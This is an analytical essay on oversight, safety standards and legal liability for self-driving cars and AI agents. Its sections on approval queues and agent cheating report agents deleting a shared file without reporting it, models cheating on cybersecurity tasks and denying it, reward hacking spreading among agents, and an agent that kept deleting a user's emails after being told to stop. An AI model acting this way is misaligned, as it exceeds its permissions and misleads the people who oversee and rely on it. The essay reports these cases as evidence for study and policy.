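Many of an AI agent's actions can wait for human review. A supervisor can leave a purchase order in a queue for half an hour with little harm, but can't put off a decision about a ship heading for a small boat. The difficulty with agents is that the reviewer may not notice what is wrong with the order.

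### People who approve what AI agents do

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

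One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40% of the unrequested ones. They spent 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds per decision. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since 88% of the group allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved about a third of the unrequested actions. But 35% allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain as a convenience.

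Yan also tested two ways of asking users for approval less often. In one, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to users, who approved 46% of the unrequested actions. In the other, users set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked them, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

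The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, whereas someone supervising a good agent might see one bad action in a day, after hundreds of harmless ones. On the other hand, no real money or files were at risk, so participants had less reason to be careful.

At 8 seconds per decision, the firm with 50 agents would need only one reviewer, busy about two-thirds of the time, instead of the three it needed when each approval took 30 seconds. The firm would save two salaries, and a manager who looked only at the queue would see nothing wrong. But the reviewer would be working at the speed at which Yan's participants let through 40% of the unrequested actions.

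*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

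In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. It makes sense to check a command that deletes a database more closely than a change to a code comment. But trust grows while an agent behaves well, so people are likely to be paying the least attention when it makes a serious mistake, much as Vasquez was on about her 74th trip around the same route.

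A reviewer who notices a problem must also be able to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. The IMO's Code calls for an immediate, independent override on ships, which an instruction typed to the agent does not provide.

### What would settle the question

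For cars, regulators need a record of every transition demand on real roads, including what the driver was doing, when she responded and how she drove for the next half-minute. Data on the slowest 1% of responses would be more useful than another average response time. For remote operations centres, the companies already have the relevant figures on requests per vehicle, time per request, and how long vehicles wait when many requests arrive at once. A licensing authority could refuse to license any company that won't disclose them.

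For AI agents, the best test would be for a firm to plant a false order among every few hundred real ones, secretly block the payments, and count how many false orders its reviewers catch at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon. If they catch nearly all of them at the speed the business needs, it is reasonable to hold a reviewer answerable for what she approves. If they miss a third, her approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the order, and the firm should answer for that order because it set her pace.

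## How good must the system be, and who tests it?

If a supervisor can't be relied on to catch a system's mistakes, the law has to rely on the system itself, and somebody must decide how well it has to perform before the human is no longer responsible for it. Britain, the United Nations and California have each tried to do this for self-driving cars. There are plenty of test scores for AI agents, but nobody has set the score an agent must reach.

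### Which human should the car match?

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked the public about three possible safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver.

The three standards allow very different numbers of crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers in one city cause 100 injury crashes a year, and 60 of those wouldn't have happened if the driver had been sober, awake and paying attention. If self-driving cars replaced all the human drivers, the average-driver standard would allow them to cause up to 99 such crashes a year, the careful-driver standard about 40, and the fault-free standard none. Crashes the cars didn't cause could still happen under the fault-free standard, for example if a tree fell on one.

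The average-driver standard is also hard to apply to a single crash. A fleet could be safer than the average driver because its cars never speed and are never driven drunk, yet still drive into floodwater that any sensible person would avoid. A regulator can judge whether a careful driver would have entered the water, but can't usefully say what the average driver would have done.

Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. According to the Scottish Law Commission, some thought all three standards were too low, and some insisted on a standard that regulators could measure. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government then proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The Automated Vehicles Act made the careful and competent driver the minimum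 standard, and also required that the vehicles make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without them.

### Ten principles and no number

Britain's self-driving test has two parts. The maker must have designed or adapted the vehicle so that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and the feature must let it do so safely and legally.

The statement of safety principles is supposed to explain what "safely" means. The draft of 17 June 2026 sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, the lowest the Act allows, though the text that Parliament approves may differ. Under its ten principles, a car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should interact safely with other road users and the emergency services, and drive itself only within the limits of its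 design. Its designers should take account of the country where it will operate. The car should also improve safety for everyone, so one that protected its passengers by putting cyclists at much greater risk could fail even if it reduced total injuries.

An examiner can observe most of these behaviours. If a ball rolls out from behind a parked van, a careful driver slows down before any child appears, and the examiner can see whether the car does the same. Britain's driving-test agency has already adapted its examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national training programme for examiners.

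Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government's consultation paper rejected this because the first British fleets will be too small to produce enough data. The human benchmark is also uncertain, since crash risk varies by type of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. The minister also has to decide before a car has any crash record on public roads.

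These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the entry test. But the draft assumes that a fleet of cars that behave carefully will be as safe as careful drivers. A car might signal, slow down and keep its distance perfectly in front of an examiner, yet mistake the white side of a lorry for the sky once in a million miles. The government must report on the fleet's performance every year, and it will need crash statistics to do so, even though they are not part of the entry test.

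Critics called the standard too low for machines that never get drunk or tired. The draft partly answers this criticism by saying that any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules, and few people drive like that on every trip. Supporters replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that a British rule stricter than the UN's would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they bring. One respondent worried that very cautious cars would provoke human drivers into driving aggressively.

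The complaint that the standard is vague is harder to answer. Members of the public in government workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and the earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. If a self-driving car brakes for a fox and the van behind hits the car, two experienced examiners could disagree about whether the car drove well. Courts have long applied the similar idea of a "reasonable person", but they do so after an accident, once they have the facts, while a company designing a car has to guess in advance what the standard will require.

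### The safety case

The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 use the same imaginary driver. They consist of two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries approve vehicles differently. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own.

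Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months.

The UN rules apply to Level 3 systems and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't prescribe a fixed set of tests. They rely more on the company's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring on the road, according to a co-chair of the drafting group cited by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

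UN Regulation 157, the older rule on lane-keeping systems, is more specific. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation uses two models of driving to classify motorway events of three kinds as preventable or unpreventable, and the system has to avoid the preventable crashes. This works for a car cutting in on a motorway, but nobody could write a model for everything that happens on a city street.

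In its safety case, a company might claim that its car will avoid a pedestrian crossing an unlit road outside a crosswalk whenever a careful driver could. It would argue that the sensors detect her early enough, the software predicts her path, and the brakes respond in time. Its evidence might include thousands of simulations, track tests with dummies, and recordings from real streets. A reviewer can question each step. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg would have failed at predicting her path.

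The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it. A reviewer can check the evidence for every claim and still miss a hazard the company never thought of. Audits of the safety management system are meant to reduce this risk. Auditors look at how the company finds hazards, who can stop a release and what happens to reports of near misses. They would have had a good chance of discovering that Uber's managers rarely checked footage of their test drivers, which a road test wouldn't show.

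The imaginary driver also gives companies a lot of freedom in how they define it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains proposed wording that describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it, and no single approach would be presumed better. One company might assume a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds and another a driver who takes 1.5, so an approval authority needs experts who can tell whether the choice is reasonable. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning, not the definitive validation of the technology.

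Monitoring after the sale is essential because roads and software change. A safety case describes a particular version of a system. If a car kept learning from every trip, evidence collected on Monday might no longer apply by Friday, and two cars of the same model could behave differently at the same junction. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by collecting data from the fleet, training a new version away from the road, and updating the safety case before releasing it. The UN's working group expects at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

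### What a clean record proves

California requires a minimum test mileage as well as a safety case. Under the DMV's April 2026 rules, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

A short calculation shows how much such a record can prove. Suppose a system completes *n* tasks without a failure, the tasks are independent, and each has the same probability *p* of failing. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

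(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same formula works for miles. If a car drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, we can be 95% confident that its injury crash rate is below about 60 per million miles.

Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash isn't much of an achievement. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver has an 83% chance of doing it. California's mileage requirement can expose a really bad system but can't show that a system is good, so the safety case has to do that.

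Waymo's own record is long enough to show more. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compared their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
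| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires it to file, published the data, and followed peer-reviewed methods. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas and leave out freeways. Waymo weighted them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. It counted its own crashes regardless of fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

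The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results directly support only the claim that Waymo is safer than the average driver. In simulations, Waymo also uses a tougher benchmark, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. It can't calculate a real-world crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. But even if drunk and distracted driving accounted for half of the human injury crashes and hardly any of the miles, the remaining drivers would have injury crashes nearly three times as often as Waymo's cars.

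Insurance claims provide a partial check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo and using its data, studied about 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The record is less informative about very rare events and new conditions. Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. None of the five cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record also pools years of software releases, so it can't show that the latest release is as safe as earlier ones.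 Waymo relies on pre-release tests and its safety case to show that.

### A competent bookkeeper, buyer or engineer

Driving has one basic test, one Highway Code and a profession of examiners. Office work has nothing so uniform, and the same AI agent may work as a bookkeeper, a buyer and a software engineer in a single morning. A competent bookkeeper notices that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, a competent buyer compares prices and reads the cancellation terms, and a competent software engineer checks who else is using a file before deleting it.

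A single pass mark for the agent would therefore mean little. It makes more sense to approve an agent for a particular job, with particular tools and limits, much as Britain plans to authorise a feature for particular roads and conditions. The comparison would then be with a careful and competent person in that job. Several of the draft British principles have obvious counterparts:

| Principle for cars | What it might require of a purchasing agent |
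|---|---|
| Obey traffic law and the Highway Code | Make no false claims to sellers, and follow the firm's purchasing rules |
| Anticipate hazards | Verify a supplier's new bank details before paying |
| Behave predictably | Tell sellers that it is an AI agent and whom it represents |
| Stay within the limits of the design | Stop and ask before an unusually large or unfamiliar purchase |
| Take account of the territory | Apply the local tax and consumer rules |

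The booking agent that invented a trade discount would fail on the first row, however cheap its hotels were.

A test for agents can borrow some of its content from professional exams, but those exams are written for humans and leave out much that examiners can take for granted. A bookkeeping exam doesn't need to check whether a candidate will obey instructions hidden in an invoice, but an agent could answer every question correctly and still obey them. A test for agents also has to check for mistakes that a competent human would never make.

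Developers may prefer to compare their agents with the average employee. A good test would count the cost of errors as well as their number. Suppose a human bookkeeper makes one error in every 200 entries and an agent makes one in 2,000. If the human's errors are mostly misplaced pennies and the agent occasionally sends £40,000 to a fraudster, the firm could lose more money with the agent.

The 3/*n* calculation also applies to agents. To show that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a tester needs to run about 300,000 tasks without one. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 tasks in total.

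Running that many tasks is easier for software than for cars. A thousand copies of an agent, each taking five minutes per task, would finish 300,000 in 25 hours. Checking the results is the bottleneck, because a person spending two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Another AI system could do the checking, but some agents cheat in ways that automated checks miss.

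The tasks must also be representative and independent. An agent that has processed 300,000 invoices from the same 40 suppliers has shown only that it can handle those suppliers' formats. Its first invoice in a foreign currency is a new kind of task. If one copy of the agent misreads a decimal comma, a thousand copies will make the same mistake at once, so their results are not independent.

### How often agents cheat

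Several recent tests measure honesty rather than skill. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which gives each of 20 models a score averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

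The models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That difference is useful to a business choosing between the two, but even 0.8% is not clearly low enough. If situations that lead the agent to cheat came up as often in a firm's work as in the test, which is probably a pessimistic assumption, the firm would get eight dishonest results in every 1,000 tasks, and most employers would dismiss a bookkeeper for fewer.

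The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. Another AI model checks each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. Because it may miss some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

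### Why a good score may not last

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat (70%, compared with 32% of those that hadn't). A firm that tests one agent by itself and then deploys 50 that share their work has therefore not tested the system it deploys.

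Bad test scores probably predict an agent's behaviour outside the tests better than good ones do. According to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, Anthropic's researchers found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a similar warning in its headline. A firm therefore has good reason to reject an agent that cheats in half its tests, but a clean record shows only that those scenarios didn't lead the agent to cheat. Even 1,000 runs without cheating would be consistent with a cheating rate of up to about 0.3% in the same scenarios, and would guarantee nothing about others.

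Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy. But this also prevents an accountancy firm from checking whether any of the scenarios resemble its own work, so the firm also needs a smaller test built from its own invoices and past mistakes.

A score for one model also doesn't necessarily apply to others of the same brand. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and the closely related Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, though Gray Swan's reports on them are dated only six days apart. An update, a new tool or new instructions from the deployer can change a model just as much. Car regulators deal with this by making somebody responsible for the system's safety throughout its life. The florist whose agent signed a two-year lease after an overnight update had no such protection, and she couldn't have run 300,000 test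 tasks before opening the shop. To protect customers like her, the developer would have to keep the old version available until somebody outside the company had tested the new one.

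## Who pays the injured, and who is punished?

Even a system that has passed its tests will eventually hurt somebody. The "responsible" party can then mean whoever pays the victim straight away, whoever bears the final cost, or whoever a court or regulator punishes, and these can be different parties. If a self-driving car breaks a cyclist's leg in England, the car's insurer would pay the cyclist. The insurer might then recover the money from the software developer, and the regulator might also fine the developer.

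It helps to decide who pays separately from who is punished, because the cyclist needs money within months, while finding out why the software failed may take years.

### The insurer pays first in Britain

A cyclist injured by an ordinary car has to show that the driver was careless. If the car was driving itself, there may be no careless driver, and she would have to prove a software fault against a company with far better experts.

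Under section 2 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. The injured person has to prove only that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. The section has been in force since April 2021, although Britain still has no authorised self-driving cars.

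Suppose her injuries are worth £200,000, but a court finds her 25% to blame because she was riding without lights at dusk. To divide the blame, the court treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. The insurer pays her £150,000, and she bears the other £50,000. The insurer can then claim from anyone who would have been liable to her.

| Why the car hit her | Who pays her first | Who bears the £150,000 in the end |
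|---|---|---|
| The driving software had a fault | The insurer | The developer, if the insurer can prove negligence or a defective product |
| A van driver forced the car into her path | The insurer | The van driver's insurer, for some or all of it |
| The owner ignored an update that she knew was critical to safety | The insurer | The owner, as far as her policy allows |
| Nobody can find out | The insurer | The insurer, and so everyone who pays premiums |

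As the last row shows, the main advantage for victims is that they don't lose out when the cause is uncertain. An insurer is also better placed to sue a developer, because it may see the same fault in 40 claims, while the cyclist knows only about her own.

The owner has less protection than the cyclist. If the owner is hurt because she skipped a critical update or changed the software in a way her policy prohibits, the policy may exclude her claim. The insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that wasn't appropriate.

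The Act covers only death, injury and damage to property, so a café that loses a day's trade because a driverless taxi blocks its street can't claim under it.

### Keepers in Germany and shipowners at sea

German law gets a similar result through the Road Traffic Act, which makes a vehicle's keeper pay for injury and damage arising from its operation even if nobody was careless. The keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have guarded against. Keeper liability dates from 1909 and doesn't depend on a driver's mistake, so German legislators didn't need a new principle for driverless shuttles.

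In return, the Act caps what a blameless keeper owes for deaths and injuries at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. It therefore matters little to a German victim whether a human or the software was driving, unless the claim exceeds €5 million. In Britain, this determines whether the victim has to prove carelessness.

Victims at sea are in a weaker position. After a collision between ships, they generally have to prove fault, and the owner can then limit the total it pays under the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims. The limit depends on the size of the ship and is in special drawing rights, an international unit worth somewhat more than a dollar. For a 20,000-ton ship, under the limits in force since 2015, the calculation for deaths and injuries is:

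3.02 million + (18,000 × 1,208) = about 24.8 million

Property claims have a separate limit of about 12.4 million. If the claims exceed the money available, the claimants share it in proportion to their claims.

An owner loses this protection only if its own act or omission caused the loss, and it either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that the loss would probably result. A master's mistake at sea rarely meets that test, because it isn't the owner's own act. Automation could make the test easier to meet. If senior managers ashore approved navigation software that they knew failed to detect small boats, a fishing crew's lawyers could argue that the company itself was reckless.

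The convention also covers charterers, managers and operators, so the company running a remote operations centre could probably limit its liability too. An independent software supplier might not be able to, which would give anyone whose claim exceeds the owner's limit a reason to sue the supplier.

### Product liability reaches software

An insurer or keeper that has paid a victim will often try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will govern such claims for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product. The 1985 directive will continue to govern older products.

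Suppose an AI agent runs a family's smart home. The developer updates it one night in January, and the next day it switches off the heating while the family is away. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the kitchen.

The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

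The family can't inspect the agent, but if they present a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and to present it in an understandable form, though the court must protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and turning off the heating in a hard frost probably qualifies. If the case is very technical and proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show it is likely that the agent was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

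The developer is liable for its updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, so it can't defend itself by proving that the agent was sound when the family bought it. It also can't rely on a contract term that caps its liability at a month's fee.

The developer has one defence that could matter a great deal for AI. It isn't liable if it proves that, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer's own ignorance isn't enough, but it might argue that no known test could have predicted the model's behaviour. Courts haven't yet decided whether that makes a defect undiscoverable. Countries may restrict this defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

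The directive would not help the florist whose agent signed a two-year lease after an overnight update, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so the florist couldn't claim for ruined stock if the pipes burst in her shop. The hotel that honoured a false discount couldn't claim either, because it is a company and lost only money.

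Many countries aren't ready to apply the directive, which takes effect mainly through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and may have to sue under the older law.

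### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida trial shows how a jury may divide the cost between a driver and a manufacturer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but didn't sound an alarm or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

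McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at that speed. But Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the company let drivers switch it on elsewhere. McGee had also had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this but hadn't significantly restricted his use of the system.

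In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

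In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it. It also warned that such verdicts would lead manufacturers to abandon safety features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a geographic limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

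The braking argument is the weakest of the three. The Chamber points out that such a system might also brake for hazards that weren't there, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator. The argument for a geographic limit is much harder for Tesla to dismiss, because its own manual already described one. A limit still might not have saved anyone, since the plaintiffs' expert conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Blaming Tesla for a third of the harm seems reasonable on that evidence.

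Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. McGee's share was about $86 million, which few private motorists could pay, and he settled with the victims separately. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victims isn't reduced because someone else was also at fault. A European court that found the car defective could have made Tesla pay all the compensation and left it to pursue McGee. European awards are usually far smaller, though.

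Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

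### How regulators punish a company

Most of the Tesla award was punishment, although it came from a private lawsuit and would go to the victims. Britain plans to leave the punishment of self-driving companies mainly to a regulator, which will be able to fine a company or suspend its authorisation. The regulator will also be able to order a company to correct a breach or prevent another (a compliance notice), or to make up for harm or inconvenience to other people (a redress notice).

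None of these requires proof that anyone intended to do wrong. If a fleet keeps blocking a fire station's exit because of a mapping error, the regulator can order a correction without first establishing who was at fault.

Criminal law applies mainly to companies that mislead the regulator about safety, and the offence is more serious if somebody then dies or is badly hurt. A company whose car makes a driving mistake therefore faces notices and fines, but it can be prosecuted for concealing the mistake. This gives companies a good reason to report faults, and the regulator needs those reports because it can't watch every car.

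### What happened to Cruise

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 is a useful test of these powers. A robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its designers intended it to pull over after a minor crash, so it tried to do so and dragged her along the street.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the staff showed it only the part of the video before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing the end. The firm found no plan to deceive, but it found that the staff hadn't mentioned the dragging, although many people at the company knew about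 it.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, with prosecution deferred |

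The financial penalties total about $2.1 million, less than half a day of General Motors' losses on Cruise in 2023, which were well over $2 billion for the year. Losing the permits did far more damage. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and it later cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, several times the total penalties.

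The British Act would probably have handled parts of this better. Its offence covers withholding information as well as lying, so a company couldn't excuse its silence by saying it had tried to play a video. The regulator could consider a parent company's turnover when setting a fine, and the individual nominated as responsible for safety information could also face prosecution. But somebody would still have had to discover the omission, and California did so only because two agencies compared what they had been told.

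### The recorded moment of handover

Many of these rules depend on who was driving. In Britain, a difference of a few seconds can determine whether the user-in-charge keeps her immunity and whether a victim has to prove carelessness. In Germany, the keeper's maximum liability can double depending on whether the person or the system was driving.

The law should consider who had control in the period before a crash, not only at the moment of impact. Tesla's Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Tahoe, and Uber's system disengaged a fiftieth of a second before the fatal crash in Tempe. If only the final moment counted, a manufacturer could escape liability by designing its system to switch off just before a collision. American crash-reporting rules avoid this problem by covering any crash in which the system was on during the previous 30 seconds.

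An ordinary event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking and steering around a crash, which may not show whether a person or the software was in control. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires a second device, the data storage system for automated driving. It records:

- when the system switches on or off, and why
- each transition demand
- when the driver overrides the system with the wheel or pedals
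- emergency manoeuvres, and stops made because the driver didn't respond
- serious faults and detected collisions

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, which is enough for all but the hardest disputes. For example, if a driver has 10 seconds to take over and the car hits a barrier about 10 seconds after the demand, the record may not show whether her immunity had ended. The record also doesn't show how the software interpreted its surroundings.

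The *Benavides* case shows how much that further evidence can matter. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for them recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found that the data had been on its own servers all along. The judge didn't find sufficient evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but she made it pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

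Both sides used the snapshot, which showed the car detecting a vehicle 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian 116 feet ahead. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. But at 62 mph a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, and drivers in experiments need 2.7 seconds on average to take over. An alarm at that point would probably have been too late, though earlier braking might have softened the impact.

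Under the EU directive, courts would presume that a car was defective if its manufacturer failed to disclose such data after a court order. Germany requires cars to record the time and place of each handover, and to keep the record for three years after an accident. Elsewhere, victims may have to act quickly. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until someone has established what happened.

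### Insurance for AI agents

Motor insurers can pay first because drivers must buy cover and a century of claims helps them set the price. Businesses that use AI agents have no general duty to insure them, and insurers have little claims history to help them price that cover.

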